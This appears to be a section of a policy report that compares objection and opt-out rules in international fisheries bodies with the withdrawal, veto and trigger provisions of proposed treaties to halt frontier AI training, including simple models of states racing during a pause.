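The Western and Central Pacific tuna commission has no opt-out. A member that voted against a decision or missed the meeting can ask a panel to review it on limited grounds. Under Article 20 of the commission's convention, no member has to apply the decision until the review is over. If the panel finds nothing wrong, the decision binds every member, including the one that complained. One complaint can therefore delay a measure for every member, which would be a serious flaw in a rule meant to stop AI training quickly. The review matters less for catch limits, because the commission adopts those by consensus, so no member can be outvoted.

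### NAFO's reform

By 1997, two years after it seized the Estai, Canada was pressing NAFO to change its objection procedure. In a NAFO working group, it proposed to keep objections but allow them only on "clear, justifiable grounds" and have experts review them (NAFO 1997). Some delegates in the group blamed objections for major recent conflicts, but there was also concern about handing political decisions to lawyers (NAFO 1997).

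The members agreed on a new text in 2007, and it came into force on 18 May 2017, as NAFO (2017) announced that day.

Article XIV of NAFO's *Convention on Cooperation in the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries* (2017) requires a member to explain its objection at the time it objects. It must specify whether it thinks the measure conflicts with the convention or unjustifiably discriminates against the member, and declare what it will do instead. A member that opts out later, once the measure has been in force for a year, has the same duties.

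Governments may want to object on broader grounds than these. In a 2018 proposal for new NAFO legislation, the European Commission wrote that the EU keeps the right to object to any measure outside the negotiating mandate its governments have agreed. Conflict with a mandate is not one of NAFO's two grounds, so the EU would have to present such an objection as a complaint about illegality or discrimination.

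#### The panel

The objector may send its case to a panel. If it does not, the members vote by mail on whether to send it, and a simple majority decides. If they decide against a panel, any member can still ask for a meeting to review the measure and the objector's explanation.

Annex II gives the objector and the commission between 30 and 45 days to form a panel of three. Each chooses one panellist, and they agree on a third, who presides. The panel then has 90 days to report.

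Read literally, Annex II also appears to let an objector block the panel by rejecting every candidate for the chair. In an ordinary dispute, the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea appoints this third panellist if the two sides cannot agree. But under the annex, the paragraph giving the president this power does not apply in objection cases.

The panel advises on whether the objector's explanation is well founded and whether the alternative measure fits the convention's aim and preserves the other members' rights. The commission must meet within 30 days to consider the advice, but the advice binds neither side. If the panel supports the objector, the commission can still leave the measure unchanged, and changing it takes a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. The objector remains exempt even if the panel rejects the objection.

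#### When the panel's advice becomes binding

A lawsuit can make the panel's advice temporarily binding. After the review, any member can begin dispute settlement under Article XV. If the two sides cannot settle or agree on another method, either can take the case to a court or tribunal for a binding decision. Both must then apply the panel's recommendation provisionally, unless they agree otherwise. This duty lasts until the court or tribunal orders something else or decides the case, or until the measure expires.

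A member might therefore sue over a one-year quota even if it expected the judgment to come too late, because the panel's recommendation would apply in the meantime. An objector's obligations are less clear if the panel had only advised the commission to keep its measure, because the convention does not specify whether provisionally applying that advice means obeying the measure.

### Could an objector run out the year?

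Canadian politicians argued over the reform in 2009, before Canada had ratified it. The fisheries minister told a House of Commons committee that a country could object "without consequence" under the old rules but would have to adopt alternative measures under the reform. An official added that objectors would have to explain themselves publicly, and that a binding process would follow if an objector rejected the outcome of the review, according to openparliament.ca.

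Four retired senior officials of the fisheries department urged parliament to reject the text. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #42 for Fisheries and Oceans in the 40th Parliament*, one of them, Earl Wiseman, described how an objector could defeat the review. The panel would report around the middle of the year, and the commission could then take its time. If the commission adopted a new measure, the member could object again and restart the process. By the end of the year, the fish would be gone. A tribunal would take years and cost millions of dollars.

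We can test this using the dates of a real NAFO decision. A letter from NAFO's executive secretary (Kingston, 2021) shows that he sent out the 2022 quotas on 5 October 2021 and that members could object until 3 December. The test works whether or not anyone objected that year. The remaining dates are calculated from the convention's time limits, ignoring public holidays.

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
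| A member objects and asks for a panel | 3 December 2021 |
| The panel forms | 17 January 2022 |
| The panel reports | 17 April 2022 |
| The commission meets and amends the quota | 17 May 2022 |
| The secretary sends out the amended quota | 24 May 2022 |
| The member objects again | 22 July 2022 |
| A second panel forms | 5 September 2022 |
| The second panel reports | 4 December 2022 |
| The commission meets again | 3 January 2023 |

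Wiseman was right that an objector could remain exempt for the whole year. It would need a second objection only if the commission amended the quota. He was wrong on a smaller point when he told the committee that the commission had no deadline for dealing with the panel's report. The convention requires the commission to meet within 30 days, though not to reach a decision.

But he gave too little weight to the possibility of a lawsuit. On this timetable, another member could have begun dispute settlement in the second half of May. If the case had then gone to court quickly, the panel's recommendation could have applied for much of 2022. The official had mentioned the duty to apply the recommendation to the committee, but that duty depends on another government being willing to sue, which is a lot to ask when only a few thousand tonnes of fish are at stake.

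Newfoundland's fisheries minister thought the new objection process was a little better but still "toothless", according to openparliament.ca. The Standing Senate Committee on Fisheries and Oceans' *Proposed Changes to the Convention of the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO)* (2009) found the testimony conflicting and asked the government to delay ratification. All the committee's witnesses worried about a separate clause that would let NAFO regulate fishing inside Canada's own zone if Canada requested it.

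#### The change in the voting rule

The reform also replaced NAFO's simple majority with a two-thirds majority. According to openparliament.ca, officials told MPs that this would protect Canada's quotas, because changing the shares would take the votes of eight of the twelve members instead of seven. Wiseman replied that it would also make conservation measures harder to pass.

The two-thirds voting rule may have changed NAFO more than the panel did, because it prevents some objections by blocking the measures that would have provoked them. In 1995, for example, it would have blocked the halibut allocation that the EU objected to.

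### Has anyone used the new procedure?

It is unclear whether any NAFO member has brought an objection before a panel since 2017. NAFO's *Administrative Report for the period September 2024 to August 2025* (2025) lists 24 meetings, none of them an objection panel, but it covers only one year.

NAFO (2018), a performance review, concluded that voting and the conditional objection procedure had led members to implement measures with "greater commitment". The evidence for this is thin. The convention had been in force for about a year, although members had applied parts of it earlier. The review also found that compliance had improved for eight to ten years after 2004 and then stayed roughly level, so most of the improvement came before the new objection rules took effect.

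NAFO agreed in September 2025 to begin another performance review. The review would be a good opportunity to publish how many members have objected since 2017, what reasons they gave and what they did instead.

### The amendments still waiting

Two other Atlantic bodies have agreed to similar duties but have not brought them into force. The Northeast Atlantic commission adopted an amendment in 2004 that would require objectors to give reasons and take alternative measures. Schatz listed it as not in force twenty years later, and there is no sign that this had changed by late 2026.

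The Atlantic tuna commission's 2019 amendment still needs about thirty acceptances, which would take about two more decades at the pace of the first seven years. The delay does not prove that governments dislike the new duties on objectors, because the amendment also changes other parts of the treaty and many parliaments may see no urgency in accepting it.

By most accounts, the Indian Ocean objection procedure is overdue for reform. A 2010 review of the five tuna bodies, which GTA, TUPA and WWF quote in their campaign against objections, called the procedure "weak and out-dated" and contrasted it with newer treaties that limit the grounds for objecting or require objectors to adopt equivalent measures.

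To limit objections, an existing body must usually persuade states to give up an unrestricted right that benefits them. The South Pacific body avoided this problem because its founders wrote the limits into the original convention.

### Should members have the right at all?

Schatz wants to phase out unrestricted objections. He reports that most scholars and performance review panels think these objections undermine a body's decisions. He quotes Lodge and colleagues' good-practice standard, under which an objector should not be able to "substitute its unilateral decision for that of the majority".

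The right to object also affects measures before members adopt them. A member that can freely opt out of a measure can threaten to do so unless the measure is weakened, and the threat is believable because the member would lose so little by carrying it out. The withdrawn skipjack proposal in the Indian Ocean is an example.

Defenders of objections say that states accept majority votes only because they can opt out afterwards. Schatz's comparison of 16 bodies gives this some support, since each body lets a member either block a catch limit or contest it. For the decisions they cared about most, founders seem to have been willing to give up the veto or the right to object, but not both.

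Abolishing objections could lead fisheries bodies to make more decisions by consensus. That would often be worse, because one member could then veto a new limit and keep the old one in place for everyone.

The argument that limits would drive members away is weaker. All twelve states and organisations that belonged to NAFO when its reform took effect were still members in 2025, and the United Kingdom had also joined. NAFO's limits are mild, so this is a weak test. The South Pacific is a better one, because Russia and Ecuador both stayed in its fisheries body after panels refused them the quotas they had claimed.

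Guggisberg considers limited grounds for objection and automatic review to be best practice. Given the fisheries record, this is the most convincing position, because such limits keep a remedy for a member that the majority has treated unfairly while making it much harder to opt out just to catch more fish. FAO's 2004 review cautions that procedures may make little difference if members lack the will to agree.

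### What the theory predicts

A small model can show why it matters how much a state loses by objecting. Suppose ten identical states share a fish stock. When one state gives up a unit of catch, the stock recovers a little, and this is worth 1 to each of the ten. A state loses q²/2 by giving up q units, so each further unit adds a larger loss than the last. A state that considered only its own interest would give up 1 unit, but the group does best if each gives up 10.

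The body now adopts a measure that requires q units from everyone. If all comply, each state gets 10q − q²/2. If one objects and the other nine comply, the objector gives up only 1 unit and gets 9q + 1/2. Its gain from objecting is therefore

(9q + 1/2) − (10q − q²/2) = (q − 1)²/2.

If objecting is free, every member gains by rejecting any measure stricter than what it would have done anyway. If objecting costs an amount C, perhaps through closed ports or lost quota transfers, the strictest measure that no member gains by rejecting is

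q = 1 + √(2C).

| Cost of objecting (C) | Strictest measure that survives (q) | Benefit to each state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9.5 |
| 8 | 5 | 37.5 |
| 40.5 | 10 | 50 |

A rule that cancels the measure after a single objection would have a similar effect here. A member that objected to the strictest measure would end up with 9.5 instead of 50, so members would not object. Real members differ too much for this to work reliably, because a state with little interest in the stock might cancel the measure anyway.

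Governments also cooperate more than the model predicts. They lose almost nothing by objecting in the Indian Ocean, yet about four-fifths of the members accepted the 2021 yellowfin plan. Some had little catch to lose, and others may value their reputation or expect to need the same partners later.

Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) models the related decision of whether to join a treaty. In his model, an agreement with no outside enforcer attracts many states only when they would gain little from cooperating. When the gains are large, states have a strong incentive to stay out. Abolishing objections would leave that incentive in place, and a state that could no longer object might decline to join.

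Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner took a more favourable view of opt-outs in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). In their model, governments face sudden domestic political pressure that they cannot predict when they sign. An escape clause lets a government depart from the agreement temporarily if it accepts a penalty fixed in advance, which makes the agreement easier to reach and less likely to collapse. Governments use the clause too often if the penalty is too low and break the agreement if it is too high.

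Unlike this escape clause, most fisheries objections carry no penalty set by the treaty, and they last until the objector withdraws them or the measure ends. The theory therefore supports some right to opt out, but not an unrestricted one.

### What the comparisons show

The broadest statistical evidence is about whether states join treaties. Bernauer, Kalbhenn, Koubi and colleagues (2013) analysed more than 200 global environmental treaties in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* Treaties with more specific obligations attracted fewer states. Monitoring and enforcement provisions had no such effect, and dispute settlement tended to raise participation. This makes it less likely that a review panel would deter states from joining. But the study did not examine objections, and states that dislike courts may have kept strong dispute settlement out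 of the treaties that mattered most to them.

Comparisons of fisheries bodies are closer to the subject but harder to interpret. SPRFMO's *Innovation in the Decision-Making Process of the RFMO's* (2018) reports that Antonia Leroy and Michel Morin compared the procedures of twelve bodies and judged the South Pacific's the most advanced. Their judgement concerns procedures, and a body with good procedures may still set poor catch limits.

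Mongabay's *Study finds more laggards than leaders among high seas fisheries managers* (2025) describes a later study that scored 16 bodies on 100 questions about their management. Among the four tuna bodies with a defined area, the Indian Ocean commission came last. Its objection procedure cannot fully explain the difference, because the Atlantic tuna commission gives its members an equally unrestricted right to object and scored higher.

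The effect of one rule is hard to isolate with so few bodies. They manage different fish and have different members, and founders may have chosen an objection procedure because they expected serious disagreements.

#### Why counting objections can mislead

Comparing the number of objections before and after a reform, or between two bodies, can mislead because the count leaves out proposals dropped under threat of objection. Suppose scientists recommend ten cuts to each of two bodies. In the first, members threaten to object and the sponsors drop six proposals. The body adopts the other four, and one draws an objection. The second body adopts all ten, and three draw objections.

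| | First body | Second body |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts recommended | 10 | 10 |
| Cuts adopted | 4 | 10 |
| Adopted cuts that drew an objection | 1 | 3 |
| Cuts that bind every member | 3 | 7 |

The first body has a third as many objections but also fewer than half as many cuts that bind everyone. Its rate of objections per adopted measure is also lower, at 25 per cent against 30. The count also does not measure how much negotiation weakened each proposal before it passed.

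A better comparison would start with the scientific advice and follow each recommendation through the proposal, the vote, any objections and the eventual catch. Researchers would still have to guess at proposals that governments never made because they knew another member would object.

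## What ways out do proposed agreements to halt AI training contain?

No treaty to halt AI training is in force, so this section compares four proposals. None gives members a right to object, but each leaves some other way to escape a halt.

### Two kinds of trigger

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Frontier training produces the most capable models at a given time and takes thousands of specialised chips. Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

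*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues calculated that sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same efficiency, 16,000 of them would need less than a day.

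A compute trigger stops any training run that uses more than an agreed number of operations. Developers can estimate that number before they start, and inspectors can check it against the number of chips and how long they run. The Antarctic krill limit similarly depends on a count of the tonnes caught.

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, such as carry out cyberattacks on its own. Someone has to test the model and interpret the result, and governments can then dispute it, as Russia disputed the stock estimates for toothfish and redfish.

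A compute trigger is weak because it measures danger only indirectly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, if the limit stayed at 10²⁴ FLOP for three years, a developer could stay within it and train a model that would have taken 27 times as much computation at the start. Their draft agreement therefore also restricts research that would make training more efficient.

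People who propose agreements to halt AI training would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. Tests during or after training have problems too. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, explain that small changes in the wording of a test can alter the result significantly. They also report an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model may score well on a test for a dangerous capability without being dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. A government that wanted its own company to continue training could use either point to dispute a halt.

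Compute thresholds are easier to check, but there is no agreement on where to set them. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, regulation would begin at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold range.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement requires states to halt AI training. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is binding, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

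At the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A capability trigger for a halt would need such methods, but agreeing on them would not stop any training.

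The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is voluntary. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it on 9 November, along with executives from ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI (Anadolu Ajansı, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*). Neither the United States nor China signed. The signers promised shutdown mechanisms but set no deadlines or common risk limits, and the French group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Without a common risk limit, the text does not specify when a company must use its shutdown mechanism.

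In the United States, by contrast, President Trump brought together technology executives in September who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed.

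### Four proposals compared

Miotti (2023) drafted a short treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, modelling it partly on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finke (2026) focused on how a limit should end in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, and assumed that China and the members of NATO would sign. Scholefield and colleagues made recommendations instead of drafting a treaty, which explains some of the gaps in their column.

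| Question | Miotti | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the halt? | A run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or human-level AI | Unacceptable risk in a model above a compute threshold | A run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or worrying behaviour in a smaller monitored run | A run above a compute limit; no figure given |
| Who decides that the trigger is met? | Each state | National AI safety institutes | Each state for the limit; a technical body for worrying behaviour | Silent |
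| By what vote? | Silent | Silent | No vote, but the US or China can veto the technical body | Silent |
| Does the halt follow automatically? | Yes, as a duty on each state | States must ensure that the developer pauses | Yes for the limit; otherwise the technical body must order a pause | Yes, as a standing limit |
| May a member object or enter a reservation? | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
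| How does the threshold change? | Yearly review, later by a new agency; no voting rule | The institutes revise it | The technical body proposes; the US or China can veto | It rises when agreed conditions are met |
| How does a member withdraw? | 6 months' notice | Silent | 12 months' notice, giving up its large chip clusters | 4 months' notice |
| What happens to violators? | Reports to the UN Security Council; no set penalty | Silent | Sanctions, loss of hardware and, as a last resort, force | Mainly damage to reputation |

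### A veto for two governments

The draft by Scher and colleagues comes closest to an automatic halt. It prohibits any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP. The prohibition applies without a vote. A government that discovers a prohibited run on its territory must report and stop it, and the run may resume only if the agreement's technical body approves.

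This limit is much stricter than the krill trigger, which was higher than the catch at the time, and it would require members to give something up from the first day. It is a third of the computation used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded it.

Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If either inspector refuses, the run cannot start. Once it has started, the technical body can order a pause if it sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", for which there is no precise test.

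The technical body answers to an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. Each can veto the body's decisions, and the articles on the Council do not bar a government from voting on its own case. Read literally, these articles let either country cancel a pause order against one of its own laboratories. The Council also needs consensus to approve a surprise inspection and, apparently, to find that a member has broken the agreement.

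This veto could be a more effective exit than an objection, which normally exempts only the objector. An American or Chinese veto would remove the order for every country, and the vetoing government would still be complying with the agreement.

The draft partly makes up for this by letting members act without the Council. If there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, another party may sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The Council reviews the action afterwards, so a veto could block an official penalty but could not prevent an attack.

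The other members have neither a veto nor a right to object, whereas every fisheries body that Schatz compared gives its members at least one of these over catch limits. Amendments take effect once the Council agrees, even if every state outside it opposes them. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly all other states, helped by security benefits, access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, sanctions. The fisheries record suggests that many governments would ask for a seat on the Council before joining.

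#### Changing the limit

The head of the technical body can change the limit at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The original limit has no expiry date.

As a result, a single government can block an increase in the original limit, but it can also end an emergency reduction by refusing to extend it. The two krill rules had the same pair of defaults. Because training becomes more efficient, a government that blocks every reduction could train more capable models each year within the same limit, without opting out of anything.

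The technical body can also exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and safety evaluations, and may let them exceed the limit. This exemption would be harder to abuse than the one for research whaling, because an international body would grant it and a rival government could veto it.

### Halts that national authorities apply

Miotti's draft uses the same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but leaves governments to apply it. Governments must keep tested plans for stopping a run before it crosses the limit or immediately afterwards. The draft also bans human-level AI however little computation it takes, but names nobody to decide whether a model has reached that level.

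The parties would review the limit in Geneva at least once a year. There is no voting rule, so they would probably have to agree unanimously to lower it, at least until they had negotiated the agency that is supposed to take over the task. They would have to report suspected violators to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto any action.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a halt in two steps. AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would set a compute threshold and evaluate every model above it during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, the states would have to ensure that the developer paused work on that model. Work on other models could continue.

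The recommendations leave open what happens if the institutes disagree. Scholefield and colleagues note elsewhere that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so other institutes would have to accept its results. A government that wanted a training run to continue would then not need to object, because its own institute could find the risk acceptable. In fisheries, this would be like letting each state assess the stock its own boats were catching.

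### What silence on objections means

None of the four proposals includes a procedure for a member to reject the training limit and stay in the agreement. Without one, a member probably cannot do this, because a treaty binds the states that have accepted it unless its text provides a way out.

Under Article 19 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may enter a reservation when it joins a treaty, unless the treaty prohibits the reservation or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's purpose. A reservation rejecting the limit on AI training would almost certainly be incompatible with that purpose, but one that kept inspectors out of military laboratories would be easier to defend. A dispute over such a reservation could last for decades, as the one over Iceland's whaling reservation has. An AI treaty could prevent such disputes by prohibiting reservations, as the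 Fish Stocks Agreement does.

Finke uses the word "reservations" for any provision that allows a treaty to change after it enters into force. In his discussion of sovereignty, he argues that governments may quickly change their minds about the risks and benefits of AI, so they will probably want a plausible way out and are more likely to break an agreement that lacks one. Defenders of fisheries objections make much the same argument.

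His precedents are arms-control and environmental treaties, while Scher and colleagues rely mostly on nuclear and chemical weapons agreements. None of the four proposals bases its exit terms on those of fisheries bodies. That comparison is original to this report, and none of these writers has tested it.

### Leaving the agreement

Three of the proposals allow withdrawal. Two of these, the draft treaties by Miotti and by Scher and colleagues, take the wording of their withdrawal clauses from nuclear agreements. A party may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party makes this judgement itself, just as a member of a fisheries body decides for itself whether to object under an unrestricted objection procedure. Miotti's draft requires the party to describe the events, but nobody reviews the description.

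Other governments may still dispute a withdrawal. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but Finke notes that many of the treaty's members do not recognise its departure.

He bases his four-month notice period on the time it takes to build a data centre. He imagines a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to match the leading members and starts building. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outside country could catch up, he would not include a withdrawal clause.

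The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues requires a state to give a year's notice before withdrawing. During that year, the state must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable, whereas a state that leaves a fisheries body keeps its trawlers. Even after the state withdraws, other members may use force against it if it tries to build superintelligence.

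A government determined to resume training might refuse to give up its chips. According to the draft's commentary, sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. The commentary describes stronger devices that the draft leaves out, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chip clusters. Another option is a chip that works only while several governments keep renewing its licence, so training would stop if they failed to agree.

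### Ending the halt

A member that does not want to withdraw may be able to wait for the agreement to expire. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. He does not specify what vote an extension would require. If it required everyone's consent, one party could end the halt by refusing, as happened with the krill area rule.

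He recognises that a fixed end date would also encourage developers to prepare for a rapid restart. He suggests that, in a deadlock over the conditions, the agreement of a chosen group of signatories could be enough to move to the next phase.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted has no end date, and either the United States or China could keep the limit in place by refusing to change it. This protects the halt from a government impatient to resume training, but it also means that the halt could continue after most members had concluded that training was safe.

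## How would an opt-out undercut an automatic halt on AI training?

When Russia stayed out of the redfish closure, the other fleets' restraint at least left more fish in the sea. A partial halt on AI training may achieve less, because a single state that keeps training can produce the kind of model the halt was meant to prevent. Whether it does so before the halt ends depends on how far behind it starts, how fast it can progress alone and how long the halt lasts.

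### Four points of exit

A state could escape a halt at four points, and each has a counterpart in fisheries or whaling.

| Point | What a state could do there | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the trigger | Hold out for a high threshold, or block later reductions | Members set the krill trigger level above the catch of the time |
| Finding that someone has met it | Dispute the test or the calculation | Russia rejected the toothfish estimates |
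| Applying the halt to a member | Object, or label a training run as exempt research | Russia's redfish objection; Japan's research whaling |
| Deciding when it ends | Refuse to extend it | The krill area rule lapsed |

A halt is automatic only if none of these steps needs the consent of the state that has to stop. Removing the need for consent from three of the steps achieves little if the fourth still requires it. Suppose a treaty forbids objections but requires every member to approve the finding that a model is dangerous. The government whose company trained the model can then block the halt by withholding its approval. Barring that government from voting on its own case would not be enough, since an ally could veto the finding on its behalf.

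Every state consents to the original trigger when it joins. But a compute limit has to fall as training becomes more efficient, and a member that can veto reductions can wait until it is able to train the systems the limit was meant to prevent without exceeding it.

Even if a halt took legal effect automatically, a government could still tell its laboratories to keep training. But if members had no right to object, this would be a clear breach, and the other members could respond to it as one.

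### A race with one exit

Suppose state A leads state B by three months, meaning that B's best models match those A had three months ago. A's newest model triggers a six-month halt for both states. B opts out and continues at its usual pace while A stops. After three months B has caught up, and by the end of the halt it is three months ahead. A therefore has reason to opt out too, in which case neither state halts.

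If L is A's lead in months, H is the length of the halt and p is B's pace as a fraction of its earlier pace, then A's lead at the end is

L − pH.

A negative result means that B is ahead.

| A's lead at the start | Length of the halt | B's pace | Position at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | Unchanged | B ahead by 3 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | Half | Level |
| 3 months | 2 months | Unchanged | A ahead by 1 month |
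| 7 months | 6 months | Unchanged | A ahead by 1 month |
| 7 months | 12 months | Unchanged | B ahead by 5 months |
| 7 months | 12 months | Half | A ahead by 1 month |
| 14 months | 12 months | Unchanged | A ahead by 2 months |

The same calculation gives the time at which B becomes dangerous in its own right. A stopped at the trigger level, so B reaches that level after L/p months. If the halt is shorter than that, B neither overtakes A nor builds a model that meets the trigger during the halt. One exit is then tolerable, though B still closes most of A's lead in some of these cases.

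An exit by A would never pass this test, because A is already at the trigger level and its next model would exceed it. A's lead over B would also grow from three months to nine.

The size of the US lead over China in AI is uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. If China opted out of a six-month halt and kept developing at the same pace, it would end the halt two months ahead given the smallest gap, or eight months behind given the largest. Negotiators would have to decide whether to tolerate an opt-out without knowing the actual gap.

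#### B may slow down without A to copy

B's pace would probably fall once A stopped. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause between two countries, divides a follower's progress into its own research and what it learns from the leader. The second part shrinks as the follower closes the gap, because less remains to learn. If the follower's own research advances at a constant speed a, the gap in capability is G, and copying closes a fraction δ of the gap each month, the follower catches a stopped leader after

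T = ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u = δG / a.

Here u is the ratio of copied progress to the follower's own when the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, the catch-up time is longer than the original lead by a factor of

(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

Applied to A's three-month lead, this gives the following times.

| Share of B's progress that came from copying A | Time B needs to catch up | After a six-month halt |
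|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | B ahead |
| 58% | 4.5 months | B ahead |
| 80% | 6 months | Level |
| 94% | 9 months | A ahead |

Nobody has directly measured how much of a follower's progress is copied from the leader. Gan inferred a share of about four-fifths from an assumed lead of about six months and catch-up time of twelve months. A rival with as much computing capacity as the leader would need only 4.4 months to close the same six-month gap through its own research.

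A halt also becomes more vulnerable to exits the longer it lasts. In Gan's main example, computing capacity keeps doubling every six months while training is stopped, so a state that leaves later has more chips to restart with. The follower's catch-up time drops from 12 months at the start of the halt to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. The other states might therefore tolerate an exit in the first month but not in the twenty-fourth, even though neither side's models have changed.

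However, a leader that is overtaken may regain its lead. In the same example, a follower that breaks out of a 36-month pause on the first day passes the waiting leader, but then has nobody to copy. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts. A government in A's position might panic needlessly about losing its lead, although B would have crossed the trigger level in the meantime.

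#### Would A follow B out?

Gan also assigned each country illustrative payoffs: 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 for racing while the other waits and 0.6 for waiting while the other races. Once B has left, A does better by racing too, since it gets 1.0 instead of 0.6.

B can foresee this. If A can restart at once, leaving takes B from 2.5 to 1.0, so an open objection should tempt it less than secret training. Objecting becomes tempting when A's restart is delayed, because B gains a head start. This could happen if B objects on the last permitted day, or if a review lets B train while A remains bound. Suppose B can object with immediate effect, but A can only withdraw, with the four months' notice that Finke recommends. By the time A restarted, it would have gone from three months ahead to one month behind.

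*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds a similar result in a model of competing firms. A firm that secretly races builds a lead equal to the detection delay multiplied by 1 − g, where g is the agreed pace as a fraction of full speed. Under a complete halt, g is zero, so a two-month delay in detection gives a two-month lead. Everyone racing is always a stable outcome, however short the delay, and joint restraint is never stable if the risk of disaster is low enough.

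High perceived risk causes a different problem. When Gan assumed a race had an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader preferred to keep waiting during the first six months of a pause, even after its rival had left, so its threat to restart was not credible. The government that takes the danger most seriously would therefore be the easiest to exploit.

A might still be right to stay halted after B leaves. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80 per cent to 29 per cent. A pause by both countries lowers it only slightly further, to 27 per cent. These results, and so the case for A waiting, depend on the strong assumption that the first country to finish developing advanced AI also ends the danger from the other's programme. Without that assumption, even a two-year pause by both leaves the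 chance at 79 per cent.

### Where the fisheries comparison breaks down

A catch limit applies to the total catch, so if one state takes 5,000 tonnes too much, others can take 5,000 less and the stock is no worse off. The South Pacific panels relied on this when they looked for ways to fit Russia's catch within the agreed limit. A shared budget for AI computation would work the same way. If ten states shared 100 units equally and one used 15 instead of 10, the other nine could use 5 fewer between them.

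Other states can offset an opt-out from a catch limit by fishing less, but they cannot offset an opt-out from a halt on training runs that cross a capability threshold. Suppose ten states each plan such a run and nine cancel. The halt has prevented 90 per cent of the runs, but the tenth state still has its model. If each dangerous model is a separate source of risk, the cancellations reduce the total risk, because there are nine fewer models that could malfunction or be stolen. If the main fear is that someone will build the first one, the cancellations only gain time.

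Fish can also recover, as the jack mackerel did, and a commission can subtract an overcatch from the next year's quota. An international panel could order a government to delete a trained model, but the model is a set of files that can be copied to many places, so the panel would struggle to confirm that no copy remained.

Publishing the model's parameters would make the step irreversible. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A halt might lengthen that gap, since fewer developers would be training, but an objector that released its own model would close it.

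#### Months of review

The South Pacific panels reported 122 to 154 days after the commission adopted the measure, and an objector in NAFO could remain exempt for a year. Two measures of AI progress suggest how much could change during such delays. Epoch AI calculated that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The evaluation organisation METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports METR's current estimate that this length doubles about every 129 days.

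| Delay | Rise in the Epoch index | Growth in the length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 122 days | 4.7 points | 1.9 times |
| 154 days | 5.9 points | 2.3 times |
| 365 days | 14 points | 7.1 times |

Epoch AI puts the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about 8 points. During a review as long as the longest South Pacific case, AI models would improve by nearly three-quarters of that amount.

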